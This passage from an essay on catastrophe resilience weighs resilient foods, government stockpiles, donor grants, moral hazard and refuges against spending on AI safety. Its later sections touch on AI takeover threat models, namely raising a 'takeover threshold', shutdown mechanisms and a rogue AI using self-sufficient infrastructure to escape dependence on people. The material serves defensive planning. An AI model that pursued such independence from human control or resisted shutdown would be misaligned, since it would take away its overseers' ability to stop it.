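| Food plans stay useful for a tenth as long | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 10 |

Someone who puts AI risk at 50% and keeps every other assumption the same would still fund the first few million dollars of food planning, but would stop well before $100 million. But a higher risk does not automatically make research more valuable. If the risk is high because the problem is extremely hard, an extra researcher may reduce it by a smaller share.

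The last row matters if advanced AI arrives soon. Denkenberger and colleagues expected advanced AI to make food plans useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. Sandberg's plans would then be useful for perhaps seven years instead of 75. But the paper may underestimate the chance of nuclear war. The survey version covers only wars that begin with a false alarm, and neither version accounts for AI making war more likely.

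### Outside estimates

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, put his own numbers into an earlier version of the food model. He disagreed strongly with ALLFED about the chance of cost overruns and how much its work would achieve if a disaster struck. With his inputs, the chance that the next dollar would do more good on food than on AI safety fell from the original 95% to 50%. For a $100 million programme, the chance fell from about 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was too low. He still considered the case for an organisation in this area fairly solid. He was less sure about ALLFED itself, because some of his colleagues doubted the quality of its work, and he wanted independent experts to assess it.

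Marie Buhl, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated that a project to demonstrate that food production could expand rapidly in a nuclear winter would lower existential risk at a cost of about $260 million per 0.01 percentage points, with a 70% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Her central estimate is close to the middle of the range that Denkenberger and colleagues give for AI safety research, and more than a hundred times the middle of their range for food. Buhl called her estimate extremely rough. Taken with Sempere's, it suggests that resilient foods may be about as good a use of money as AI safety research, and that the published ratios are too favourable to resilient foods.

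The case for resilient food is easier to make if we count only people alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a cost of $0.20 to $400 per life saved by preparing for a loss of about a tenth of the world's food production. By their own model, AI safety costs $16 to $12,000 per life saved, and the best global health charities cost $900 to $7,000. If even $400 per life is roughly right for the food work, a government could justify some of it without any view about the far future.

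### What governments store

Most public money for resilience goes into civil defence. Governments vary widely in what they store and how much they expect from households.

| Programme | Who holds the supplies | What they should cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU preparedness strategy of March 2025 | Households | At least 72 hours |
| Sweden's advice to the public | Households | At least a week |
| Switzerland's compulsory stocks | Importers and other companies | About three to four months of basic foods, and up to four and a half months of fuel |
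| Taiwan's reserves | The government and energy companies | At least three months of rice, but only about 11 days of natural gas |

War, blockades, extreme weather and pandemics were the main reasons for these programmes. Cyberattacks are a more recent reason, and attackers can now use AI, but no government set up any of them for fear of losing control of an AI system.

The supplies would still be of some help in an AI-caused emergency. A household with three days of food could cope with an ordinary blackout, and Swiss food stocks might last through the first months after severe damage to the grid. Neither would last the roughly ten months that relocated crops would need after a nuclear war. Gas is Taiwan's largest source of electricity, so a blockade could cause power shortages long before rice ran short.

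Switzerland's food stockpiling system may be the easiest to copy. Companies rotate the stocks through normal trade, which keeps the food fresh, and consumers pay for it through slightly higher prices. Such programmes can easily lapse during a long peace. Sweden got rid of most of its food stores after the Cold War and has recently begun to rebuild some.

### What donors fund

Philanthropists increasingly use the word "resilience", but seldom for food or backup power. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes the case for funding resilience in *Building global resilience to AI risks*. It wants to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of ability at which an AI system could disempower humanity, and lists seven ways to do this. They include better shutdown mechanisms, training officials to resist blackmail, keeping advanced AI out of nuclear command and, last on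 the list, general disaster preparedness.

Founders Pledge argues that few donors fund this work, that it helps against several dangers at once, and that it may be easier than prevention because it can build on existing crisis management. The last argument is convincing for food stores and emergency plans, but weaker for shutting down a capable and hostile AI system, which may require as much technical knowledge as preventing one.

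The accompanying grant of $156,770 went to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the American government could detect and respond to AI threats. Global resilience is also one of four priorities in Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave away $1.67 million in 2025, including grants for work on nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

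Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the fund made five AI grants worth over $1 million in total. They paid for tests of whether AI systems manipulate people, a shared format for test results, and coordination between policy groups, but none of the money went to food, power or refuges. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and communications in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions.

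The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The work on biological threats includes protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, so some of the money may reach measures that would help in an engineered pandemic. The work on model safety includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

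### Why governments spend so little

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires many people to cooperate. Legislators must pass laws and provide money, agencies must work together, and hospitals, schools and power companies must improve their own defences. In the United States, procedures added over decades have given many people the power to block or delay such work.

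Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting AI companies would gain only a few months, because competitors and freely available models soon catch up with the leaders. If governments relied on restrictions alone, a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could leave everyone unprotected. Restrictions still look easier than preparing for a catastrophe, because a president can impose them alone with emergency powers and the burden falls on the companies that many people blame for the danger.

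Their argument is about people misusing AI, mainly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A few months' delay might be worth much more if the danger were an AI system that nobody could control. Their explanation for the neglect also applies to food and power, because plans to convert paper mills or isolate waterworks need the same slow cooperation.

### What a household can do

Individuals can prepare now, and Norman recommends measures that are cheap and useful in many kinds of disaster. He suggests buying a reusable respirator with good filters, for roughly £20 to £40. Household members may need different sizes to get a proper fit, and the respirator seals best on a clean-shaven face. He also suggests unique passwords, two-factor authentication, backups, and an agreement with family members never to act on an urgent request for money without checking through another channel. Finally,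 he recommends storing enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks. All of this should take about a week and a few hundred pounds, after which he thinks people should return to preventing the worst outcomes. The advice goes somewhat further than the EU's 72-hour guideline, but a household that followed it would still depend on public plans in an outage of several months.

### Could preparation weaken prevention?

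People who feel protected may take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. A government with plans to feed its people might be less afraid of nuclear war or might let a company release a more dangerous AI system.

Denkenberger and colleagues used the Cold War to estimate how much moral hazard could reduce the benefit of resilient foods. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, and Mikhail Gorbachev gave it as one reason for reducing Soviet weapons. Arsenals shrank by about 20% during the Cold War. The team thought this would have reduced the damage from a war by only about 10%, because the extra warheads would have hit less populated places. From these figures they calculated that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of resilient foods by about 1%. They used averages of 4% and 0.4% for this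 reduction in the two versions.

That may be too optimistic. If a tenfold rise in expected deaths cut the damage by 10%, then food plans good enough to reverse that rise might increase the damage by about 11%. If the plans also prevented 30% of the resulting loss, the total loss would still fall by 22%, since 1.11 × 0.70 is about 0.78. The plans would still be worthwhile, though their benefit would be about a quarter smaller.

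The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let m be the share of the harm that preparations remove, and h the proportional increase in the chance of a disaster because people feel safer. Preparations do more good than harm if

h < m ÷ (1 − m)

If preparations remove 30% of the harm from a disaster, they become counterproductive only when they raise its chance by more than about 43%. If they remove only 1%, as the earlier example assumed for the existential risk from takeover, a rise of just over 1% cancels the benefit. Moral hazard is therefore most worrying for the dangers that these measures reduce least. A government can sensibly advertise respirators as protection against a pandemic, but telling people that food stores make it safe to build a superintelligence would be reckless.

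In the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues set average moral hazard at zero because they thought it could work in either direction. Knowing that a backup plan exists might lead people to protect the grid less, but it might also deter terrorists who want to destroy civilisation from attacking.

### Are refuges only for the rich?

Most people could not afford a place in the private shelters that Beckstead surveyed. This is unfair, and it could also weaken prevention if executives and politicians with their own bunkers worry less about risks that everyone else still faces.

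Refuges for the survival of humanity do not have to work this way. Hanson's preferred occupants, foragers and subsistence farmers, are among the poorest people in the world. A publicly funded refuge could choose people by skill and then by lottery, and could exclude those who decide whether to take the risk. This would answer the objection about wealth but still leave most people outside.

Resilient foods are much fairer than refuges. Even a 10% fall in food production could raise prices beyond what the poorest can pay, and Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that 500 million people could die as a result. Cheap extra food would mainly save people too poor to buy the remaining grain. Who benefits would still depend on trade, since a rich country could develop the foods and keep them for itself.

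### Would it take money from alignment research?

Donors who worry about AI may have a fixed budget, and some would regard money for seaweed farms as money taken from alignment research. In an earlier version of the companion paper, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AI safety was more important than resilience and should receive more money in total. But they claimed that resilience, the neglected cause, offered better value for the next dollar.

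In practice, their advice would once have reversed the order, because they wanted to spend most of the $100 million for food within a few years, when AI safety was receiving about $10 million a year. Today that $100 million would be less than the OpenAI Foundation's first set of resilience grants.

Much of the money could also come from elsewhere, such as humanitarian aid, which amounts to about $30 billion a year and loses some of its gains to food shocks. Engineers who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar would not otherwise be working on alignment. The greater concern is that this work will draw away people who could do either, and take up the time of officials who have only a few meetings a year about catastrophes.

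### Is there enough time to build?

If dangerous AI is only a few years away, slow projects may finish too late. If people need protection for the next five years, a measure that takes one year to prepare covers 80% of that period, while one that takes four years covers 20%. Over 20 years, the same measures would cover 95% and 80%, so quicker measures have a much larger advantage when the period is short.

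Printed instructions, lists of codes, respirators and basic radio equipment could be ready within months. Telling governments that resilient foods exist is also quick, and Denkenberger and colleagues think it would help a good deal even before any pilot plant had run. Replacing large transformers, rebuilding grids or expanding industries would take years. Short timelines are therefore a reason to begin with plans and small stocks and to postpone expensive construction. They are a weaker reason to do nothing, because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and other hazards could strike first.

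### Could the same equipment help a hostile AI?

A power station that runs without staff, repairs itself and resists attack would be valuable after a disaster, but equally valuable to an AI system trying to end its dependence on people. Automated farms raise less concern than robot factories and protected data centres because machines do not need food.

Two kinds of protection against losing electricity can conflict, most sharply when people need to shut down the grid to stop a rogue AI. A grid that nobody can knock out would make it harder to cut off the AI's power, while hand pumps, ploughs and instructions for farming without fuel would make the blackout easier to survive.

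Engineers can avoid some of this by giving waterworks and hospitals their own power and manual controls instead of protecting the whole grid. Human operators cost more than automation and might respond more slowly in an ordinary storm, but an AI system could do little with the equipment unless the operators cooperated.
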